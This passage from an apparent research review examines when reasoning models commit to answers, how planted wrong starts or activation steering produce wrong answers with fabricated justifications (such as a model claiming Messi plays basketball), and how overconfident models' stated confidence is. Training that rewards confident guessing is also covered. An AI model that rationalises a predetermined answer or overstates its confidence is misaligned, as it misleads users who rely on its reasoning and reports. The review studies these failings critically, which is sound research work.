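| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT (law-school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

The difference in flaws is large only on CSQA. On GPQA and MuSR, the prematurely confident chains had about 10% more flaws than the others, and on MuSR they had fewer at some other cut-offs.

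The rank correlation measures the trend in confidence, not its level. If agreement with the final answer rises steadily from 90% to 100%, the correlation is 1 and the chain counts as progressive, although its answer hardly changed. If agreement fluctuates at a low level and jumps only at the last checkpoint, the correlation averages 0.25, so many such chains count as premature even though they settled only at the end. These undecided chains may well contain more flaws, which could explain part of the difference.

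Wrong answers often come with flawed reasoning, so Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct answers alone. On CSQA, the auditor found a flaw in 10.0% of the prematurely confident chains and 4.8% of the others. The figures were 12.5% and 3.7% with a cut-off of 0.5, and 5.8% and 4.8% with a cut-off of 0.8. Wrong answers therefore don't explain the whole difference, but its size depends on the cut-off. On MuSR, the auditor found a flaw in 67.2% of correctly answered chains, so either many flaws don't make the answer wrong or the auditor flags too much.

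The size of the gap also depends on the auditor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced o3-mini, the gap on CSQA narrowed to 9.6 percentage points (30.0% against 20.4%). On the other benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 found a flaw in about 90% or more of the chains, which left little room for a difference.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard such auditing is. The question asks which idea James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might not like. The model reasons that James would probably favour "control model", and it answers "manual". At every checkpoint, at least 92% of the forced answers were also "manual". Because the question asks what James would dislike, his favouring "control model" is a reason to reject that option, but Gai and colleagues treat the answer as contradicting the reasoning.

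In another example, a model clearly contradicts itself. Asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, it reasons that murder doesn't prevent going to jail but causes it, and then answers "go to jail". This is what we would expect if the model had chosen its answer beforehand, but the researchers don't report when it settled on the answer.

They also examined 100 Countdown puzzles solved by a 3-billion-parameter model. With a cut-off of 0.5, 37.3% of the prematurely confident chains had flaws, compared with 11.8% of the others (two of only 17 chains). Here the researchers compared forced answers with the correct answer instead of the model's final answer. A chain that never reaches the correct answer then shows no rise in confidence and counts as premature, so the measure itself produces some of the correlation. Among chains with correct answers, the rates were 13.3% for the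 prematurely confident chains and 6.2% for the others (one of 16).

### How training can favour early answers

Gai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can encourage early guesses on hard problems, even though these guesses rarely earn a reward. They explain this with two quantities. Reasoning utility is the gain in accuracy from building up to an answer instead of settling early. Reasoning accessibility is how often the model already builds up to its answers at the start of training.

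Suppose gradual reasoning solves a hard puzzle 30% of the time and an early guess solves it 5% of the time, but the model reasons gradually in only 2% of its attempts. A group of eight attempts then has an 85% chance of including no gradual reasoning. Any correct answer in such a group is a lucky guess, and training on it makes the model more likely to guess early. Gradual reasoning still has a higher average reward per attempt, so training should eventually favor it, but the shift may be very slow.

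To estimate utility, the researchers trained one model with a reward for building up gradually and another with a reward for settling early, then compared their accuracy. They estimated accessibility from a model at an early stage of training. Two kinds of three-number Countdown puzzle had similar utility, and premature confidence ended lower on the kind with higher accessibility. Two kinds of four-number puzzle had similar accessibility, and premature confidence ended lower on the kind with higher utility. These two comparisons are consistent with the account but are only weak evidence for a general rule.

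As puzzles got harder, accessibility fell steadily. Utility rose at first, then fell because the model failed on the hardest puzzles no matter how it reasoned.

Before any reinforcement learning, premature confidence on chemistry questions also increased with model size across Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. This may be because larger models know more of the answers, as Boppana and colleagues' results on factual questions suggest. If so, settling early is not a fault.

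### A reward for settling later

The remedy that Gai and colleagues propose, progressive confidence shaping, changes the training reward. Unlike training that teaches models to report their confidence accurately, it aims to change when the answer emerges. At six checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of the reasoning, the method samples ten forced answers and records the share that are correct. It multiplies the six shares by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 and adds up the results. A high total counts against the attempt. For example:

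| Share of forced answers that are correct | Total |
|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0 |
| Rises steadily from 0% to 100% | −0.70 |
| Jumps from 0% to 100% halfway | −0.90 |
| Always 0% | 0 |
| Falls from 100% to 0% halfway | +0.90 |

Training subtracts a small multiple of this total from the attempt's usual score, so a chain that is right from the start scores lower than one that becomes right along the way.

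An attempt that never reaches the right answer gets a total of 0, as does one that is right throughout. Gai and colleagues used the average total to measure accessibility, so the low accessibility they report on hard puzzles may come partly from failed attempts rather than early commitment.

The remedy raised single-try accuracy in every comparison they reported:

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
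|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Countdown | 3 billion | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Hard Countdown | 3 billion | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Science questions | 1.7 billion | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions | 4 billion | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions | 8 billion | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard competition mathematics | 7 billion | 32.2% | 35.1% |

On hard Countdown, the share of chains with flaws fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, and the average total fell from −0.018 to −0.298. More correct answers would lower the average total even if their timing stayed the same. But if wrong attempts contribute about 0, the average for correct attempts fell from about −0.09 to −0.49, so the right answer probably emerged later.

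Part of the accuracy gain has nothing to do with early settling, because the method also gives partial credit to attempts that find the right answer at a late checkpoint and then lose it. When the researchers adjusted the scores of correct attempts only, accuracy on hard Countdown puzzles rose by 24 points instead of 42. That 24-point gain is their best evidence that discouraging early answers helps. But the paper's appendix gives the ordinary model's accuracy on these puzzles as about 30%, not 19.1%, which would make both gains smaller.

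Ordinary training had also gone unusually badly on the hard puzzles. With 128 tries per puzzle, the ordinarily trained model solved only 24.0%, barely more than with one try, so it must have been repeating much the same failures. The model trained with the remedy solved 81.2%. In other Countdown runs, ordinary training produced models that wrote an equation with no reasoning. When prompted to write out its reasoning, one of these models solved 59% of 100 puzzles, compared with 98% for a model that had kept its reasoning. The remedy may work largely by preventing such training failures. Comparing it with a reward for longer reasoning would help show whether the timing of the answer itself matters.

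The gains on competition tests come from very few problems. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, which is two more problems out of 30. On HMMT, another school competition, it rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, also two problems. The researchers used performance on HMMT to choose which version of the model to evaluate, so that gain may be overstated.

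### Planted wrong starts

A more direct test is to give a model a wrong start and see whether it recovers. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek V3.2 on two kinds of grid puzzle. In Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands with bridges that can't cross. Each island's number is how many bridges it needs, and all the islands must end up connected. In Undead, the solver places monsters in a grid with mirrors so that the number of monsters visible along each line of sight matches a clue.

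In the baseline condition, the model received about the first 15% of a correct solution and had to continue it. In the other conditions, the researchers changed this opening. In the premature-commitment condition, they replaced it with moves that were wrong from the first step but broke no obvious rule. They used roughly 100 puzzles at each of three difficulty levels. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

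| Opening | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.2 | 44.7 |
| Wrong from the first move | 45.4 | 33.3 |
| Correct until a final move that breaks a rule | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Correct moves, but the drawn board doesn't match them | 58.4 | 33.0 |
| Correct, then two wrong paths tried and undone | 62.2 | 39.0 |

A wrong opening lowered accuracy by 20.8 points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead. The paper's introduction gives about 11 points for both, which doesn't match its detailed results for Bridges. Losing the correct opening doesn't explain the drop, because in a separate test with no opening, the model solved 74.0% of Bridges puzzles and 44.0% of Undead puzzles.

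On Bridges puzzles, the harm from a wrong start depended on difficulty. The model solved 93.9% of easy puzzles after a wrong start and 91.7% after a correct one. On medium puzzles, a wrong start lowered its accuracy from 82% to 43%, and on hard ones from 32% to 8%. The model recovered less often when there were more possibilities to search.

Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that repeated reasoning, meaning retrying the same moves without real variation, is harmless. The losses of 4.0 and 5.7 points in the last row were not statistically significant. But the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of several points, and on Undead, a control with random material of similar length caused a significant loss of 9.0 points. The two planted detours were also much shorter than the text a model produces when it repeats itself for thousands of tokens.

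"Premature commitment" here means that the model keeps building on a wrong partial solution, though the final answer may still be open. This differs slightly from the term's meaning elsewhere in this literature. The experiment shows that wrong early moves can cause wrong answers, but not that deciding too soon causes those moves. A model asked to continue a partial solution may also treat it as sound and rely on it more than it would on its own first idea.

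To see how often models make this error unprompted, the researchers had GPT-5-mini label DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning on five kinds of puzzle. GPT-5-mini flagged premature commitment in 32% of 455 failed attempts. On hard Bridges puzzles, it flagged the error in only 14% of attempts, although DeepSeek failed most of them. If the labels are roughly right, wrong commitments seriously hurt performance when they occur but account for a minority of the failures on Bridges.

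### Flawed first steps

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models write 64 chains of thought for each of 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and dropped the problems that a model always or never solved. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model answer at that point. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when this early answer was wrong. The gap was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest.

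This is still a correlation, and the first steps counted as "wrong" include some that are sound but unfinished. A chain that has the correct answer after one step is naturally more likely to end with it.

The researchers then tested the effect of planted errors. They took a model's summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and presented the rest as the model's first step, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.8% with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one. Larger models' scores fell less. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 100% to 85.8%, and Qwen3-235B from 100% to 78.7%.

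These drops overstate the harm because the baseline is a model given a nearly complete correct solution. The fair baseline is the same model working on the same problems from scratch. If Qwen3-235B would solve 79% of them that way, the planted error did no harm.

To save computation, Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens per problem, had a separate model choose the 16 most promising, and completed only those. A majority vote over the 16 answers was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a vote over 16 unselected attempts, depending on the model. This small gain suggests that openings don't largely decide the outcome, but voting already cancels out some bad starts, and the model that chose the openings may not have been very good at it.

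### Wrong turns that models took themselves

Planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first invalid step in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning chains on competition mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro judged each step, and people checked its judgments. More than 85% of the first invalid steps fell within the first 30% of the chain.

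That figure makes errors look earlier than they are because failed chains are so long. An error at token 1,000 is 40% of the way through a 2,500-token chain, but only 20% of the way through if the model continues without making progress until the chain reaches 5,000 tokens.

Zhu and colleagues also restarted failed chains from the last valid step and let the model continue several times. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new continuation reached the right answer, so the model could have avoided those errors. In the other cases, which may be nearly 80%, every new continuation failed, and the problem was more likely too hard for this small model.

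*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) runs a similar test on a larger model, Qwen3-4B. It cuts the model's failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and generates 16 new continuations from each. In the examples shown, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. The model and the problem were the same before and after the drop, so the text written between those points must have made success less likely. This is good evidence that a model's own wrong turn can cause a wrong answer, at least in those examples.

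Such failures to recover depend partly on how a model was trained. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), researchers trained a model to continue from the openings of failed attempts, and it became better at recovering from misleading early reasoning.

Without such training, the text after the commitment boundary seems to correct few wrong answers. When Scalena and colleagues stopped models there, the reasoning was up to 55% shorter and accuracy barely changed. This doesn't show whether the models would have been more accurate if they had committed to an answer later.

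### Pushing a model towards an answer

Researchers can also try to change a model's early leaning directly, as Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of two-option question. They trained a simple classifier to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, the classifier usually ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On logical deduction, the most structured of the four tasks, the figure was only 69% to 88%, apparently because the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

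The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in random directions. In some cases the model generated a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, its premises were true but its conclusion didn't follow from them.

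The experiment shows that an internal leaning can produce both a wrong answer and a justification for it. But the push continued at every token the model wrote, including the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that an early leaning alone is enough to cause them. In a reasoning model, the same kind of push rarely changed the answer.

Early reasoning can also move a model towards a wrong answer that it didn't favour at first. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examines the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to multiple-choice questions about images. It measures the model's preference among the options at five points from the beginning to the end of its reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option led by the midpoint and stayed ahead. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead on average, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong one.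 After the first quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266.

Two-thirds of the errors settled later or changed after the midpoint. The 33.8% is also hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for correct answers, which may settle just as early.

Pan, Xu and Shen tested whether such answers could still change by shifting some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image. They did this only while the model wrote its final answer, and left its reasoning intact. The shift corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of its right answers wrong. Some settled answers could therefore be reversed, though most of the errors remained. They also found signs that the image still supported the correct option when the text didn't, but they describe those measurements as correlational.

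### Misreading the puzzle

Maniparambil and colleagues tested nine prompts meant to make a model plan ahead or go back when stuck, an obvious remedy if early commitment were the main problem on hard puzzles. They used 50 medium and 50 hard Bridges puzzles. With the best prompt, a short example of recovering from a wrong move, the model solved 61% overall, compared with 60% with the ordinary prompt. A one-sentence instruction to backtrack raised accuracy on medium puzzles from 80% to 84% but lowered it on hard ones from 40% to 28%. Eight of the nine prompts did worse than the ordinary one on hard puzzles. These results don't rule out a benefit from committing later, because the prompts may not have changed when the model committed.

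According to the researchers, the main bottleneck on Bridges is working out the constraints from a grid of text characters. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 17.3 percentage points more Bridges puzzles when they wrote the grid as rows of integers, which the software divides into tokens more evenly. The same change lowered accuracy on Undead by 26 points, so it doesn't help on every type of puzzle. They also gave the model tools that tracked its moves and reported how many bridges each island still needed, which moves were legal, and which islands were connected. With these, it solved 50% of the hard puzzles instead of 40%, but that is only five more puzzles out of 50 and could be chance. A tool that only applied the moves and redrew the grid lowered accuracy to 26%.

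This finding is compatible with the harm that wrong starts cause. A model that miscounts an island's remaining bridges may place a wrong one, build on it, and never return to the count. It would then fail both because it misread the grid and because it committed to the mistake, and correcting the misreading would prevent the commitment. But even with accurate information about every island, the model failed half of the hard puzzles, so misreading the grid can't be the whole explanation either.

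## What a model's confidence is and how well it matches accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals that it may be wrong, because the user then knows to check it. Researchers use the word "confidence" for four different signals, which can disagree on a single question. Take the earlier problem of counting even three-digit numbers, where the right answer is 12 and ignoring the word "even" gives 24. A model that answers 24 might produce these signals (the figures are invented):

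| Kind of confidence | How to observe it | Result for the answer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Assured tone | Read the wording | "The answer is clearly 24" |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | 85% |
| Token probability | Read it from the network as the model writes its final answer | 99% |
| Agreement across samples | Ask ten times and count | 60% (six answers of 24, four of 12) |

Users notice a model's tone first, but tone is hard to compare with accuracy because it isn't expressed as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them.

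When a model states its confidence as a number, such as "85%", it generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may partly reflect how people write about confidence. On one test, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, and people often round this way too.

Token probability depends on where the researcher measures it. Once the chain of thought contains "so the answer is 24", repeating 24 is an easy prediction, so a probability of 99% is little evidence that the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues warn of this problem in their comparison of token probability and stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence and were usually slightly worse calibrated.

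Measuring agreement across samples reveals errors that vary from one try to the next, such as those that Kelly and colleagues found with Humanity's First Exam, but not errors that the model repeats. Most models in Wunderlich's car-wash test gave the same wrong answer, walking, in all ten tries. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, and most of the studies below use stated confidence, which is available from any model.

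### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, and a negative value means underconfidence.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch at each level of confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

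ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 60% confidence and five with 90%:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Above 75% | 5 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is (5/10 × 0.20) + (5/10 × 0.30) = 0.25. Overconfidence is only 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, because underconfidence in the first bin cancels most of the overconfidence in the second. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and putting all ten answers into one bin would lower it to 0.05. But it can never be smaller than the size of the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives a quick check on published figures.

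Some tests use a root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. Here it gives √(0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 0.255.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right, its ECE is 0, but a user can't tell which 30% to check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could get every answer wrong and have no calibration error if it gave each one 0% confidence. If it gave 0% confidence to every answer and all of them were right, it would have the worst possible error.

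In the study by Michael and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of only 0.05 on 86 logic questions, with an accuracy of 95.3% and an average confidence of 99.72%. It got four questions wrong. Summed over all the questions, its confidence fell short of 100% by 86 × 0.0028 = 0.24. Even if the whole shortfall came from the four wrong answers, the model's average confidence in them was still 94%.

### Eleven models on six tests

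Michael and colleagues preregistered their main analyses. They asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. Averaged over all the tests, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Weighting the paper's detailed results by the number of questions lowers these figures to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

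The average hides large differences between the tests. The table shows the mean for the 11 models, in per cent.

| Test | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic problems from the law-school admission test) | 86 | 84.0 | 58.6 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers, about half of them false) | 1,790 | 68.9 | 52.1 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 92.4 | 82.0 |
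| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 751 | 60.6 | 53.4 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 995 | 91.0 | 96.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 82.0 | 94.4 |

The models were most overconfident on the logic problems, the most clearly structured of the six tests. In one example, the solver must pick the schedule of student reports that satisfies rules about who can speak on which day. The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests. A different mix of tests could therefore have widened or removed the average gap.

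The logic average also combines two distinct groups of models. Four models got at least 95% of the problems right, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was 15 percentage points underconfident. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, but their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, was right 38% of the time, while its confidence averaged 90%. These seven models accounted for nearly all of the overconfidence on this test.

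### Predicting a lifespan

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval for this study to vary a question's difficulty while keeping its subject the same. The model receives a person's sex and current age and guesses the age at which they will die. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from American life tables by adding the chances of death at each age in that range. They can therefore compare the stated probability with a known one instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

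On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' average reported confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the actual probability did.

The five models the study classes as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

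Some of this advantage may come from memory. An automated judge found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had used specific values from the life tables in at least half of their responses. The difference remained among responses with no sign of this, with averages of 0.044 and 0.133, but only 35 to 45 such responses were left for each of those three models.

The two groups also overlap. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 count as reasoning models but scored only 42% and 45% on the logic problems, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted as a chat model, scored 97%. The two Claude models may have run without extended reasoning, yet they were well calibrated on LifeEval, so something other than long reasoning may explain part of the difference between the groups.

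### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have long known that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same hard-easy effect in language models and favour regression to the mean as the explanation.

A model's confidence is a noisy estimate of its accuracy. If the model misjudges how hard some questions are, its estimates will, on average, be less extreme than the truth. It can therefore be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones without being overconfident overall. Suppose its accuracy and confidence both average 70% across many tests, but its confidence moves only half as far from that average as its accuracy does. On a hard test where it gets 40% right, its confidence will be 55%, or 15 points too high. On an easy test where it gets 96% right, its confidence will be 83%, or 13 points too low.

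This explains why we should expect some overconfidence on any hard test, but users still get too little warning from the stated numbers on hard questions. The explanation is also a weaker excuse on LifeEval, because the question gives the margin, and a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one.

Michael and colleagues measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which they defined as 1 minus the best possible guess's probability of success. The slope is 1 if a model guesses well but ignores difficulty, because its confidence stays the same while its accuracy falls. The slope is 0 if its confidence follows its accuracy exactly. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. The average slope was 0.732 for the chat models and 0.168 for the reasoning models, with DeepSeek-R1 lowest at 0.053.

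### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures come from a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which now has 2,500 academic questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test lists each model's accuracy and its RMS calibration error, based on stated confidence. At launch, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%.

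Errors have fallen since then but remain large. In November 2026, the highest-scoring entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39%. The runner-up, with an accuracy of 46.5%, had the lowest error on the board, 20%. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article gives the first five models in the table below, which were on the leaderboard by May 2026. The two older OpenAI models come from Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*

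| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Approximate error with random confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 29 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 | 41 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 51 |

The last column applies an idea from Han and colleagues, who replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100%. If accuracy is a, and confidence has nothing to do with whether an answer is right, the RMS error should be about

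√(1/12 + (0.5 − a)²)

The first term is the variance of the random numbers, and the second is the squared gap between their average and the model's accuracy. When Han and colleagues ran this comparison, they got 36% for o3 and 45% for o1. Both results are lower than the formula's, so the column, if anything, makes the models look better by comparison. Six of the seven still did worse than random numbers would have.

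Their confidence may still be informative. A model could give its wrong answers 80% confidence and its right ones 95%, which would help a user choose what to check, and still have a large error because its confidence is too high overall. A model can also have a lower error than another even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The error for o3 was much lower than for o1 mainly because o3 spread its stated confidence almost evenly from 0 to 100%, but Han and colleagues saw no clear relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy.

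They also tested both models on GSM8k, a set of simple math problems. On these, o3 was underconfident, with 97% accuracy and 84% confidence. Asking o3 to explain its confidence raised its confidence to 90% and cut its calibration error from 24% to 9%, although it never gave the explanation. Between GSM8k and Humanity's Last Exam, o3's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points and its confidence by 29. For o1, accuracy fell by 88 points and confidence by 7, from 100% to 93%.

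### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary hard questions because of how its questions were chosen. Submitted questions went to human review only if several leading models failed them or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right. If a test-maker keeps only the 200 questions the model got wrong, the model's accuracy on that test is 0%, but its confidence is still 80%. The test shows 80 percentage points of overconfidence, all of it due to the choice of questions.

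Later models were not used to filter the questions, so the effect on them should be smaller. It may not disappear, because a question that misled one model can mislead its successors for the same reason. We can't tell from the leaderboard alone how much of the error comes from this selection. But selection probably doesn't explain all of o1's error, because many of these questions are visibly harder than GSM8k problems, and a well-calibrated model should have lowered its confidence by more than seven points.

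Errors in the answer key add to the problem. According to the Wikipedia article, the research group FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer with 95% confidence is marked incorrect and appears overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the test, was built partly to measure how such errors distort reported accuracy and calibration.

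### Does longer reasoning raise confidence faster than accuracy?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a longer chain of thought could make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In their account, the model converges prematurely, adopting a hypothesis at the start and then writing text that agrees with it. The more such text it writes, the better supported the hypothesis looks, so its confidence rises. The conclusion follows if the model never changes its first hypothesis, but real models sometimes do.

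Their experiment used 47 trick questions and four prompts, ranging from a request for a direct answer to a request for a full exploration of several approaches. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, completed all four. From the direct-answer prompt to the full-exploration prompt, its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while its confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, therefore roughly halved, from 49 points to 25, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The gap did widen between the second and third prompts, because accuracy fell from 73% to 65%, but with so few questions this could be chance.

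Hiremath and Hiremath instead base their case for drift on the ECE, which they report as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four prompts. If their overconfidence figures are right, these values must be wrong, because the ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was never below 0.245. Only 42% of the responses in the study were usable, and they acknowledge that a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is uncertain.

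The 11-model study allows a better comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model but trained R1 to reason at length. The table shows their results as percentages.

| Test | V3 confidence | V3 accuracy | R1 confidence | R1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic) | 63.8 | 34.9 | 99.7 | 95.3 |
| BoolQ (trivia) | 92.9 | 82.9 | 95.6 | 84.5 |
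| SciQ (science trivia) | 86.6 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 97.6 |
| SAT-EN (reading) | 72.9 | 94.8 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| LifeEval (lifespans) | 63.7 | 53.3 | 57.2 | 54.4 |

On the logic problems, R1's confidence was 36 points higher than V3's and its accuracy was 60 points higher, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 29 points to 4. On the trivia and reading tests, R1 was more confident than V3 but about as accurate. This improved calibration on SciQ and SAT-EN, where V3 had been underconfident, but made R1 slightly more overconfident than V3 on BoolQ. On LifeEval, R1 was less confident and better calibrated than V3, perhaps because it recalled the life tables.

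The answer may therefore depend on how much reasoning can help. Written steps help a model solve structured tasks, so accuracy can rise faster than confidence on them. On questions that only require recalling a fact, more reasoning may add confidence without adding knowledge. This comparison involves only two models, which differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. A cleaner test would give one model the same questions under several reasoning limits and record its stated confidence at each.

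Reasoning length can't be the only influence on a model's confidence. Both o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, but on Humanity's Last Exam o1's stated confidence averaged 93% and o3's averaged 55%. Differences in training, including what developers reward, probably explain much of the gap.

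## Why training rewards produce confident guesses, and how calibration is trained

If the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Suppose a model trained in the way DeepSeek-AI described answers a question 16 times, with one lucky guess, 14 wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The lucky guess scores +3.87 and the other 15 answers score −0.26 each, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as it discourages a wrong guess.

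*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the same argument to tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives partial credit, so a developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to train models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

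Their proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, one with a 75% chance earns 0, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Stating the threshold matters because otherwise a test has to favour either cautious models or bold ones. With a stated threshold, a model that can estimate its own chances does well at any setting.

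The incentive to guess doesn't fully explain overconfidence, because a model could guess and still say it is only 10% sure. An outcome reward doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence is accurate, so the model would get the same reward as if it had claimed to be certain.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

According to results reproduced in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning.

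More recent experiments have had mixed results. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model with an ordinary outcome reward and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) made similar comparisons. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence before and after this training.

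| Study | Model and training task | Practised, before | Practised, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
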